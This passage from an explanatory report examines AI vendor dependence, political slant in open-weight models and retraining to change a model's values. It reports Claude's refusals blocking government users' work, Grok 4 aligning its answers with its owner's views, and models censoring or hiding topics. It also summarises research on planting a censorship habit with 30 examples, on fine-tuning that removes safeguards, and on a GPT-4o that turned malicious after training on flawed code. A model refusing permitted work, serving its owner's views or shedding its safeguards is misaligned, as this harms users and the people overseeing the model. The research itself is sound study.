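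On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Section 4713, the law at issue, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product's design, integrity or operation. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority read "manipulate" as "arrange, operate, or control", so the word did not require a bad motive.

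Anthropic acknowledges building restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing certain tasks. The majority concluded that training a model in this way manipulates its design and operation. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that Anthropic would use training to block work that the Pentagon considered necessary and within the contract. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the judges considered those intentions legally irrelevant. Anthropic's lack of access to the model after delivery also made no legal difference. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought the training alone could constrain the Pentagon's operations.

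The worry had some basis in experience. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic had said in February that, as far as it knew, its two exceptions had never affected a government mission. Both statements can be true, because a model can refuse for reasons unrelated to surveillance or autonomous weapons. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to resolve the problem.

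Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "or otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious additions, so it should cover only similar acts of deliberate subversion or deception. She warned that the majority's reading could let the government label any contractor a supply chain risk for enforcing lawful terms that officials dislike. National Law Review (2026) gives examples of ordinary business features that might now qualify, such as a software company's ability to cut off customers who do not pay.

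The majority is more persuasive about the danger to an operation, because if Claude refuses a task at a critical moment, Anthropic's good intentions do not help the commander. Henderson is more persuasive about the consequences of the majority's reasoning. Every major developer, including those that publish their weights, trains its models to refuse some requests and to prefer some kinds of answer. If this is manipulation, it seems the Pentagon could exclude any model, and officials could apply the label only to developers they dislike.

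The two courts interpreted different statutes, and the majority said it did not disagree with Lin's conclusions about hers, so their legal rulings did not conflict. But they disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin saw retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, while the majority saw a dispute over a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*,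 thought the full court would probably grant the request, because the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The losing side could then ask the Supreme Court to review the case. For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it on Pentagon work, while Lin's injunction still blocks the wider ban.

### What open weights would have changed

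Open weights would have added little protection against a remote shutdown or a silent change, because isolation had already removed both dangers. A customer can therefore end most of a developer's live influence over a closed model if it controls the machines and the network and decides when to install new versions. The Pentagon had the money and bargaining power to get these terms, along with models made for customers like it. The finance ministry from the earlier example would more likely have to accept a vendor's standard package. It should at least insist on cutting the outside connection itself, so that it doesn't have to rely on the vendor's word that nothing leaves the network.

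An open-weight model with a permissive licence would have settled the quarrel over permitted uses, and probably prevented it, because the Pentagon would have had no contract terms to negotiate and no need to ask anyone for an exception. Some open-weight licences do restrict use, as the first Llama model's did. Anthropic could not switch off a deployed Claude, but that did not give the Pentagon the right to keep using it after the contract ended, whereas a permissive licence normally does not expire.

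The restrictions that the appeals court cared about are a harder case, because an open-weight model also keeps its developer's trained refusals. With an open-weight model, though, the Pentagon could have tried to train them out itself instead of asking Anthropic to do it. Whether a military should be able to remove such limits so easily is a separate question. Amodei argued that Claude could not be relied on in autonomous weapons, and removing a refusal would not make it more accurate.

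Open weights would have done even less about secret alterations made before delivery, which became the government's main technical worry in California. Having the weights gives an operator more ways to look for a planted behaviour but doesn't guarantee finding it. The Pentagon could also require Anthropic's executives to answer under oath in an American court, and had spent 18 months vetting the company. It would have much less hold over a foreign laboratory that posted its weights online.

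Katsas's concern about the model supplied three months later also applies to open weights, though less severely. An operator can keep its old copy and choose its next model from several developers, so no single company's new red lines would bind it. But it still depends on developers to publish new models, and if AI changes as quickly as Katsas assumed, the old copy will soon be much weaker than the models its rivals use. Anthropic, by contrast, was willing to keep supplying new models, subject to its two exceptions.

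The US government took Claude away from its users. The Treasury removed Anthropic's models within a week of Trump's post, and the agencies responsible for health, housing finance and federal personnel also moved to cut off access. Anthropic had not withdrawn its models from any of these agencies, most of which had no part in the dispute. Self-hosting an open-weight model would not have protected them, because the president could have ordered them to stop using that model too.

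## Values and biases that come with the weights

Anthropic openly trained restrictions into Claude, and the Washington appeals court treated that training as a danger in itself. Downloaded models also have trained preferences, which their developers often do not disclose and sometimes do not notice. Some cause refusals, which are easy to see, but a finance ministry has more to fear from preferences that change which options a memo mentions and how it describes them.

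### How a slant enters a model

A model learns what people usually write about a subject from its pre-training text, so whoever publishes most has the most influence on it. In a Nature study, Waight and colleagues (2026, described in Fortune, 2026) found more than three million Chinese-language documents with material from state-coordinated media in CulturaX, an open dataset for training LLMs. Several Claude and GPT models reproduced distinctive phrases from such media at rates of 3% to nearly 10%, a sign that they had learned from it. When the researchers trained Meta's open-weight Llama 2 13B further on this kind of text, its answers became more favourable to the Chinese government.

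This can happen without any developer intending it. According to *The Surprising Way China's Censorship Is Shaping American AI*, in The Gold Report, state sources write a large share of the text online in Chinese, while in English a much larger pool of other text dilutes what they write. Molly Roberts, who co-wrote the study, expects authoritarian governments to rely on this method more once they notice that it works. An operator can therefore inherit the influence of a government that had no dealings with the developer.

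In post-training, the developer chooses the example replies and writes the guidelines for the people or programs that rate them. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) showed that a few examples can instil a political habit. They trained a small Alibaba model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on 1,000 worked solutions to reasoning problems mixed with 30 censored replies about Taiwan. The model then gave censored replies to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan and began to censor other topics sensitive in China. Its scores on three mathematics and science tests barely moved, so a buyer who checked only the usual capability scores would have missed the change. Because Qwen came from a Chinese developer, though, it may have picked up the habit faster than another model would have.

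The law can also require a slant. tportal's *Kineski AI chatbotovi izbjegavaju politička pitanja, mijenjaju temu ili ponavljaju službene stavove* summarises China's 2023 rules, which oblige AI companies to promote "core socialist values" and forbid content that could incite subversion or damage the country's image. Companies whose systems could mobilise the public must pass a security review and register their algorithms. If a developer trains a model to comply and then publishes the weights, the published model has the same slant. In the United States, by contrast, The Gold Report describes a rule under consideration at the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, that would make companies disclose when they have programmed a political slant into their products.

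Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that post-training changes the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, so it is not the removable layer people often picture. Lin also argues that the model was not neutral before post-training, because its training text already carried the omissions and norms of the people who wrote it.

### DeepSeek-R1, hosted and downloaded

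DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, writes out its reasoning before it answers, and DeepSeek offers it both as a hosted service and as a download. Lin explains that DeepSeek's own app filters the model's replies and can interrupt or overwrite one about, for example, the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The filters run on DeepSeek's servers, so the download doesn't include them.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, tested the hosted version of DeepSeek's R1. They asked it in Mandarin to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese censors had suppressed. Twelve topics got no answer; DeepSeek's service returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" for four and a blank for eight. For another 72, R1's reasoning mentioned the topic's key words but its final reply contained none of them. None of this happened with 20 comparison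 topics unrelated to China.

Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek's general-purpose model, V3, and had it write the answer, to see what R1's replies had left out. Compared with V3's answers, R1's replies played down government transparency, accountability and public mobilisation. The keyword count is a crude measure, since a reply can discuss a protest without naming it. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a filter or the weights caused a given omission.

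Naseh and colleagues tested the downloadable version of R1. They asked it 30 questions on each of 96 topics, again drawn from censored Chinese articles. They counted a reply as censored if R1 skipped its reasoning and either refused or gave a stock answer favourable to China. R1 censored every reply on 66 topics, and two-thirds of replies on the least censored topic, the Great Leap Forward. In a larger set of questions that R1 censored, 97.3% of the replies were stock answers and the rest were refusals. For example, when asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times.

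Naseh and colleagues took care to separate political censorship from ordinary caution. An older set of 1,156 questions about the Chinese Communist Party proved unsuitable because OpenAI's o3-mini-high also censored about 83% of them, and many asked for something dangerous. The researchers therefore dropped every question that any of three American models flagged as harmful. An operator testing a model for political censorship needs a similar comparison.

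The two studies used different questions, so the difference between their rates does not show how much the filters add. Downloading the model removes the error messages and overwritten replies, but most of the political behaviour remains. Running a local copy does let an operator set an alarm for replies in which the reasoning is empty.

Models related to R1 censored few of the questions that R1 censored. DeepSeek-V3, which contributed to R1's training, censored 13% of them. Six smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 censored at most 0.3%, perhaps because the training examples rarely touched on politics. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) similarly reports that a DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model distilled from it described "internment-type facilities". An operator therefore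 cannot infer a checkpoint's slant from the name of its family and has to test the file it will use.

### Newer measurements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a testing centre within NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards agency. It measures the share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model's answers agree with. In September 2025, according to NIST, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as American models did. The gap was smaller for one of the newer models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives DeepSeek V3.1's score as 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

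CAISI's most recent censorship scores date from December 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions by then, so these scores cannot be compared with those from September. Its later evaluations did not cover censorship. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro for capability and cost, and *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) added security and safeguards. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face used against its intruder, by running the downloaded weights on its own servers, and warned that Z.ai's hosted version might behave differently.

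CAISI is not a disinterested judge. When NIST published the September results, Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary who later had Fable 5 switched off, said they showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Private testers have found a slant in the same direction, but their figures vary widely. The German company Aleph Alpha, which competes with Chinese developers, put 967 sensitive topics to models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that the models gave balanced answers only 17% to 41% of the time.

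Much of the gap between 7% and 83% comes from differences in what the testers count. CAISI's score rises only when an answer agrees with a particular claim, while Aleph Alpha counts everything short of a balanced answer, including refusals and changes of subject. A ministry can learn very little about how a model will handle a trade dispute from a figure such as "26% censored".

In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, written for the evaluation company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) tested Chinese, American, European and other models with hundreds of open questions. DeepSeek's latest model often refused to answer, while other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions instead. However, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes when asked whether China violates human rights, and listed the documentation.

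Chinese models gave answers more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, and American models shifted the same way, but much less. Telling a model that it worked for a US company usually reduced this bias. So did running a Chinese model inside a coding agent, software that lets a model carry out tasks in steps. Operators control the language, system prompt and surrounding software, so they can influence the bias without retraining the model.

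### American models, and Grok 4's owner

American open-weight models have biases too, and these do not always favour the United States. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked several models to write protest flyers. According to The Gold Report, Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick always complied when the target was President Trump or King Charles III, but sometimes declined when it was Xi Jinping or the king of Thailand. Nicolas Suzor, who led the study, thinks one cause is a safety feature meant to protect users in countries that jail people for criticising the head of state. He also thinks AI companies have paid too little attention to the problem.

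If he is right about the safety feature, a well-meant rule biased an American model towards two authoritarian leaders. An operator considering Maverick should repeat the test on its own copy, since a hosted version can have filters that the download lacks.

Elon Musk's company xAI released the model Grok 4 in July 2025. Soon afterwards, users asked it whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and it sometimes searched X, the social network Musk owns, for his posts on the subject before answering. Willison, the programmer who later publicised the hidden limits in Fable 5, reproduced this and found nothing in the system prompt that told Grok to do it. He guessed that the model was drawing on the facts that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI.

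xAI's explanation was much the same. Asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that as xAI's product it should find out what the company or Musk had said and align itself with that. xAI presented this as a fault and changed the system prompt to stop it.

The explanation is plausible, partly because the searches were visible to users, and anyone planting a loyalty on purpose would have hidden it better. But the behaviour served the owner whether or not anyone planned it. xAI corrected it with new instructions, not by changing the weights, so someone running the same checkpoint without those instructions would probably have seen the behaviour return. Without internet access, the model could not have looked up Musk's posts, but it could still have relied on what it learned about his views in training, and no search would have revealed this to users.

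Willison also got a different result when he reworded the question to ask whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported. A finance ministry would do better to ask the model for the strongest case for and against a digital tax than for its opinion.

### Slant in advice

Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu compared four Chinese models with five Western ones, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, on 145 politically sensitive questions. Forsal's *Chińskie vs. zachodnie AI* reports that one answer described Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize and died in custody, as a Japanese scientist. Most officials would catch that error, but they would be less likely to see the problem with an answer on internet censorship that left out the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, and said that the authorities manage the internet in accordance with the law. Each statement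 in such an answer can be defensible, and a reader who doesn't already know about the firewall won't notice the omission. According to tportal, DeepSeek's answers were inaccurate 22% of the time, more than double the rate of comparable models from outside China. Pan and Xu do not attribute all of this to state pressure, because Chinese models also learn from different text.

A slant in framing can appear in nonpolitical work. Ozerov found that some models given routine tasks, including OpenAI's latest image model, inserted official Chinese terms that imply Taiwan is part of China. If a ministry clerk uses such a model to label the countries in a table of trade partners, the ministry may publish a diplomatic position that nobody chose. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, distinguishes censorship, which removes content, from the Chinese Communist Party's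 policy of "guidance", which shapes opinion through what the content includes. The report found guidance in chatbots built on Chinese models, and a test that counts refusals would miss it.

A model can also favour one option over another. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, built a benchmark of 400 foreign-policy scenarios and asked seven models, including Llama 3.1 and the French company Mistral's open-weight Mixtral, what a government should do. The smallest Llama and Alibaba's Qwen2 recommended escalation significantly more often than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All seven treated countries differently to some degree, often recommending milder action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* later applied the benchmark to DeepSeek and found its advice hawkish, particularly in scenarios involving Western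 countries.

These models are now old, and their exact scores matter little. But American, French and Chinese models shared a tendency, which does not fit the simple explanation that each model serves its maker's government. The tendency may come from training on the same accounts of which countries intervene abroad. It is also not clear that milder advice for Russia benefits Russia or anyone else.

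The three effects can combine in a single memo. The finance ministry might ask a model how to respond to a foreign tariff. The model might list negotiation, a complaint to the World Trade Organization and a delay, but leave out retaliation. Or it might put retaliation last, with two paragraphs on the costs and one sentence on the benefits. Either memo would look competent. The ministry can't tell from one memo whether the model would have written the same about a different country, so it has to ask many times.

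### A test with matched questions

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a ministry writes 100 short case files, each about a hostile trade measure. It makes two versions of each file that differ only in the country imposing the measure, which is either the developer's home country or another country of similar size. It then asks the model for a recommendation on every version. The model advises retaliation in 62 of 100 cases against the other country and in 48 of 100 against the developer's own, a gap of 14 percentage points.

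Some of that gap could be luck, because a different 100 cases would have given somewhat different counts. The usual estimate of the variance of a share p from n cases is p(1 − p)/n, which gives 0.62 × 0.38/100 = 0.00236 for one country and 0.48 × 0.52/100 = 0.00250 for the other. The standard error of the gap is the square root of their sum, about 0.07, or 7 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 0 to 28 points. The model may have a very large bias or practically none, so the ministry should not accuse anyone yet.

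If the ministry repeats the exercise with 400 new case files and gets the same shares, the standard error halves to 3.5 points and the interval narrows to about 7 to 21, which makes chance a poor explanation. Running the original 100 files four times each would not achieve this, because it would average out the model's random choice of words but still cover only the same 100 situations.

The calculation does not use the matching, which can reduce the number of files needed. Suppose that in the first 100 pairs the model advised retaliation against both countries in 42, against neither in 32, against only the other country in 20 and against only the developer's own country in 6. The totals are still 62 for the other country and 48 for the developer's own. The gap comes entirely from the 26 pairs in which the advice differed, and a paired calculation gives an interval of about 4 to 24 points.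 The ministry would have had reasonable evidence of a real difference without writing 400 more files.

A real difference in a model's advice may not be bias, because retaliating against the developer's home country might be a worse idea, for instance if the ministry's country sells more there. The case files should therefore state the same trade figures for both countries, and the ministry can add a version with invented country names. It can also run the files through models from other countries. If the gap appears in all of them, the cause is probably the facts or shared training text. If it appears in only one and favours that developer's government, the ministry has good reason not to use that model for the dispute. The ministry should also choose its comparisons beforehand, because if it tests 20 pairs of countries, it can expect about one to show a difference significant at the 95%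 level by chance.

The form of the questions can distort the result. Ozerov found that forcing models to answer yes or no changed their answers, sometimes substantially, and made them reason much more often about what the tester expected. The ministry should ask for ordinary memos, in its working language and with the system prompt and tools that its staff use. Someone can black out the country names before officials mark which memos recommend retaliation, so that the officials' opinions of the two countries don't affect the count.

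This test finds only a slant that depends on the country named. A model that steered every government away from taxing AI companies would pass it. To look for that, the ministry can vary the company, asking about a tax that would fall mainly on the developer and then about the same tax falling on a rival. The ministry would still miss a behaviour that someone had hidden behind a trigger.

If the ministry finds a slant in a model, it can switch to one from a country with no stake in the matter, or try to train the slant out. The Texas lab Nous Research claims to have cut the share of propaganda-like answers given by Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B from 22% to 1%, according to Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba’s AI to say things China usually censors*, but the Swedish agency found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the slant.

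## Changing a model's values by further training

An operator that finds a slant in its model can try to change the model instead of replacing it. Giving the model instructions or documents leaves its weights unchanged, while low-rank fine-tuning adds a small set of trained numbers to them. An operator with enough staff and chips can update every weight according to principles it has chosen. The best-documented attempt at full retraining comes from Thomson Reuters, the news and legal-information company, and Imperial College London. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe changing a Chinese model's political answers for very little money. They found in their own tests that the change also damaged the model in ways that took far more training to repair.

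### Instructions and retrieved documents

Lin distinguishes information in a model's weights from information in its context (the text the model receives with each question) and in outside stores such as a database. An operator can change the context and the stores without any training.

The finance ministry could add a line to the system prompt telling the model to discuss retaliation whenever it compares responses to a tariff. This costs almost nothing and works immediately, and anyone in the ministry can read the line or delete it. xAI used the same method to stop Grok 4 from looking up its owner's opinions. But someone at the ministry must first notice that the model leaves out retaliation.

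Retrieval supplies a model with facts. When an official asks a question, the operator's software searches a library of trusted documents and gives the model the relevant passages. Thomson Reuters tested how much this helps by comparing its full system, which can search the company's legal databases, with the same model restricted to news search. On legal questions, expert judges who did not know which system had written which answer preferred the full system 57% of the time and the restricted one 24%. On general questions they preferred the restricted one, by 39% to 32%. A ministry can expect a library of tax and trade documents to improve answers about tax and trade, and perhaps to worsen answers on other subjects.

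A model can also fail to use the library. Chen and colleagues found that every model they ran sometimes answered a research question without searching, though some did so a hundred times as often as others. A typical answer of this kind cited seven invented web addresses. In one task, a model with access to the Reuters archive was asked what Nordic leaders had said about the future of the Arctic Council. It wrote a fluent account with links to Reuters articles, without searching the archive.

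Even a model that does read a document may add to it. One model, asked to condense an English court's guidance on lay helpers, wrote that courts let them speak only "in exceptional circumstances", a threshold that was not in the guidance. A model summarising a trade treaty for the ministry could likewise add a condition and attribute it to the treaty, and the official would catch the error only by checking the treaty itself.

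Chen and colleagues dealt with both faults by training. They collected cases in which one model searched and another made up its answer, or one summary stayed closer to the source than another, and trained their model to prefer the better reply. An operator that starts by supplying documents may therefore still end up changing the weights.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means showing a model examples of the replies the operator wants and adjusting the weights until its replies come closer to them. Adjusting every weight of a large model takes many chips, because the training program has to store several numbers for each weight. Low-rank fine-tuning, usually called LoRA, avoids most of this storage by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small addition to them.

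Most of a model's weights sit in large tables called matrices. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns takes a list of 4,096 numbers, which represents the text at some stage of processing, and turns it into another list of 4,096. Low-rank fine-tuning replaces W with

W' = W + BA

where B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix of the same shape as W, so the two can be added. The number 16 is the rank of the addition.

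W contains 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. B and A contain 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 each, or 131,072 together, so the operator trains a little under 0.8% as many numbers.

The matrix A reduces the 4,096 incoming numbers to 16, and B builds the whole correction from those 16, so the correction can respond to only 16 features of the text at that point in the model. One of them might loosely track whether the text concerns trade retaliation, although the features that training finds are rarely so clear-cut. Sixteen features are often enough to change a model's tone, format or narrow habits, but a large body of new knowledge is harder to fit in.

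Chen and colleagues found this limit when they trained a model on legal texts. Low-rank training protected the model's general skills, but it reduced the model's learning of law by about as much. After the remaining stages of training, the model was no better at law or anything else than one that had not been trained on those texts.

Changing a model's values may take fewer added numbers than giving it new knowledge. The team used rank-one additions while searching for a way to change their model's political answers, which for a matrix of the size above means only 8,192 numbers. This fits the earlier finding that 30 censored replies were enough to teach a small Alibaba model to censor.

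An operator can keep A and B in a separate file and switch them off, or merge them into W permanently. Keeping them separate makes checking easier, because the ministry can ask the model the same question with and without its own training and see how the training changed the answer.

### Snowdon: new political answers for about 200 chip-hours

Thomson Reuters wanted a model for legal, tax and news work that it could own and run. It started from Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 397 billion weights, and repeated the work on the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B. The team called the models with changed values Snowdon, then trained Snowdon further to produce Thomson. Imperial College described the Snowdon method in a separate technical report, also in August 2026.

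The team took its principles from the Public AI Constitution instead of a company's private rules. Outsiders can comment on the constitution and help write it. Anyone may also use and modify it, so a ministry could write its own version.

The team first edited the weights directly, without training. It compared the model's internal activations on sensitive political questions that brought out the unwanted behaviour with its activations on neutral questions. The average difference gave a pattern associated with slanted answers, and the team edited the weights to weaken it. Because a crude edit of this kind also harms unrelated abilities, the team estimated which parts of the activations mattered most to the model's other answers and made most of the change elsewhere. For the same reduction in slant, this version disturbed the model's other behaviour 51% to 80% less than the ordinary edit.

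The team then used direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of replies to make the better reply more probable relative to the worse one. Experts questioned an early model on subjects from mathematics to contested history and corrected its replies to fit the constitution. In each pair, the corrected reply was the better one and the original was the worse. To get more pairs, the team had three open-weight models rewrite Qwen's answers according to the constitution and another model discard rewrites that were evasive or out of date.

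Three other developers' models helped write the replies from which Snowdon learned neutrality, so any slant those models share could pass into Snowdon without the experts noticing. An operator can reduce this risk by having its own staff write all the examples on the subject that matters most to it. For the finance ministry, that might be a few hundred memos on taxing AI companies.

Chen and colleagues put the computing for the large Snowdon model at 210 chip-hours. At the rate implied by their figures for Thomson, about $5 an hour, this would cost roughly $1,100. The figure probably includes only one trial edit, but they describe a search of 201 trials. Even if every trial took as long as that one, the search would have added about 4,300 chip-hours, or some $22,000, which is surely less than the cost of the experts' time.

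### Thomson: three weeks of training and $40 million

Thomson needed much more work. The team first gave Snowdon another round of pre-training on 200 billion tokens, chosen from more than 19 trillion. A third came from the company's own archive of news, contracts, court rulings and regulations, another third was rewritten versions of those documents, and the rest was general text to preserve the model's other skills. The model still lost some of those skills, so the team averaged the new weights with those from before this training, which restored most of them.

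The team then trained the model on more preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and a program adjusts the weights to make the highest-scoring ones more likely. Part of this stage again concerned values. Experts collected contested issues in more than 100 countries, such as Turkey's withdrawal from the Istanbul Convention on violence against women. The team wrote rules for a good answer on each issue, and software turned this material into provocative questions. One asked the model to pretend to be a Thai government spokesperson and endorse the country's marriage equality law. Another model scored the answers, deducting points for partisan advocacy and for dodging the subject.

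No more than three dozen engineers and scientists worked on the project, and they never had more than 368 Nvidia B200 chips at once. The final run for the large model took three weeks and about 88,000 chip-hours, and cost under $450,000. The entire project, including staff, experts, suppliers and experiments, cost about $40 million. Chen and colleagues say that most of the money went on research and software they can use again, so a second model should be cheaper. A ministry starting from nothing would still have to pay the full project cost, and it probably would not have a legal publisher's archive or lawyers to write test questions.

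The scores below are for the large models, answering after writing out their reasoning.

| Test (out of 100) | Qwen3.5-397B as downloaded | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
| Robustness (two legal tests) | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |
| Safety cases passed | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |
| Long research tasks on tax | 78.7 | 70.4 | 82.4 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
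| Average of all tests except the safety cases | 73.0 | 73.6 | 78.5 |

Thomson had the highest neutrality score of the ten large models compared, ahead of GPT-5.4 (83.8) and Claude Opus 4.8 (82.8). The smaller model's score also rose, from 78.5 to 91.5 in the Snowdon version and 98.5 in the Thomson version. A gain this large is unlikely to be due to chance on a few questions.

It is less clear how much this result would mean to a ministry. Chen and colleagues tested their own models, and Thomson Reuters has a product to sell. The team kept the neutrality test separate from the questions used in training, but a test written by the people who trained a model is likely to reflect their idea of neutrality. Outsiders can check the smaller Thomson model, whose weights are public. The test also covers contested political subjects rather than policy advice, so a model could describe the Istanbul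 Convention fairly and still recommend milder retaliation against China than against Canada. The ministry would have to run its matched case files on the retrained model to check for such a bias.

Choosing a different model might have achieved nearly as much. GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face used after its break-in, scored 91.0 for neutrality without retraining, higher than Snowdon. Two other Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K3, scored only 31.3 and 33.5. An operator should therefore test several models before paying to change one. Some firms still start with a low scorer. According to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), the legal startup Harvey built its Tenet model on Kimi K3, presumably for its other abilities.

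### What the new values damaged

The robustness score combines two tests. In one, a user orders the model to write a legal argument that relies on a court ruling that has since been overturned, and the model should not comply. The other checks whether a model notices that a question leaves out something essential, such as which country's law applies. Snowdon did almost as well as Qwen on the second test, scoring 51.1 against 52.7. If the combined score is a simple average, nearly all of the drop came from the first test, where the score fell from about 81 for Qwen to about 33 for Snowdon, then recovered to about 63 for Thomson.

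After the retraining, Snowdon was more balanced about politics but much more willing to do the wrong thing when told to. An operator that looked only at the neutrality score would have considered it a complete success. But an adviser needs to object when, for example, a minister asks for a memo supporting a tax on a legal ground that is no longer valid.

The safety results are similar. Chen and colleagues ran 11,167 test cases on each of the large models, including attempts to trick it into harmful answers, requests for private information and prompts that invite it to make things up. Snowdon passed 78.8%, compared with 95.9% for the original. Its pass rate fell from 94.7% to 65.2% on reliability of information, its worst category, and from 93.4% to 74.8% on handling harmful requests. Like Qwen, it answered almost every harmless question that sounded dangerous. These results are consistent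 with Snowdon having lost some of its caution in general, not only about Chinese politics, but the tests cannot establish the cause.

The team's earlier checks had missed this. On a smaller test used while developing Snowdon, refusals of unsafe requests fell by only 0.8 percentage points. On the full set of cases, the pass rate fell by almost 15 points, with the model answering without written reasoning in both tests. The two tests measure different things, but a ministry that relied on the smaller one would have put a noticeably less careful model into service. Snowdon's score on long tax research, which is close to what a finance ministry does, also fell by more than eight points, although the measure of general ability used in development, an average of 18 tests, stayed within a point of its starting value.

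GLM-5.2 wrote many of the safety test questions and graded all of the answers, and nobody compared its grades with human judgement. On the cases about political views, Snowdon scored 72.4% against Qwen's 97.8%, although it did much better on the separate neutrality test. The two tests may reward different behaviour. Snowdon's training penalised vague answers on sensitive subjects, while another grader may give higher scores to answers that say less. GLM-5.2 is also a Chinese model, so its grades on political questions need checking. Operators have to decide what they count as neutral before they can tell which score to believe.

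Thomson's later training, which included examples of safe replies and rewards for them, repaired most of the damage. The resulting model passed 93.4% of the safety cases and beat the original on tax research, but it did not fully regain the original's robustness, and its coding got slightly worse. The value change did far less harm to the smaller model, lowering its score by 1.5 points on the safety cases and 1.4 on robustness. An operator can't use the results from one model to predict how much the same kind of training will harm another.

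Work on other models suggests why side effects like these are hard to foresee. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code containing security flaws the user had not asked for. The model then gave malicious answers on subjects unrelated to code, such as that AI should rule over humans. It did so in about a fifth of its replies to a selected set of questions, whereas the original model never did. When the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a security class, the effect disappeared. The model seems to have learned something about bad intentions as well as code.

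A ministry might train its adviser on old memos that played down awkward costs to please a minister, and the model could learn to hide bad news more generally. Nobody has shown that this happens with policy memos, but the risk is a reason to choose training examples for honesty as well as style.

Harmless examples can weaken safety training too. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that models complied with more harmful requests after further training on ordinary instructions and replies. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps of further training or fewer have been enough to deliberately undo existing protections in open-weight models. An operator that trains a model for thousands of steps on tax documents may therefore weaken or remove its protections unintentionally.

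### R1 1776, and whether the old answers come back

An operator also needs to know whether retraining has removed a slant or only covered it up. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 study in which Jain and others concluded that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, and that a little more training can revive the abilities underneath. Training can alter weights all over the model and still leave the old behaviour easy to recover, so this finding is compatible with Lin's point that fine-tuning rewrites the same weights that hold a model's knowledge.

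In February 2025 Perplexity, an American company that makes an AI search engine, released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained to answer the questions R1 censored, and published the weights. People with knowledge of Chinese censorship had picked out about 300 sensitive topics, and Perplexity trained the model on some 40,000 questions in several languages. Perplexity reported that R1 1776 answered such questions fully and reasoned as well as R1.

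Later in 2025 Can Rager and colleagues examined a smaller version of R1 1776, with 70 billion weights, using a method that searches for subjects a model avoids. The model did well at full precision, but a compressed copy, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory, went back to refusals in line with Chinese government positions. Rounding the weights was apparently enough on its own to disrupt the fragile change made by further training.

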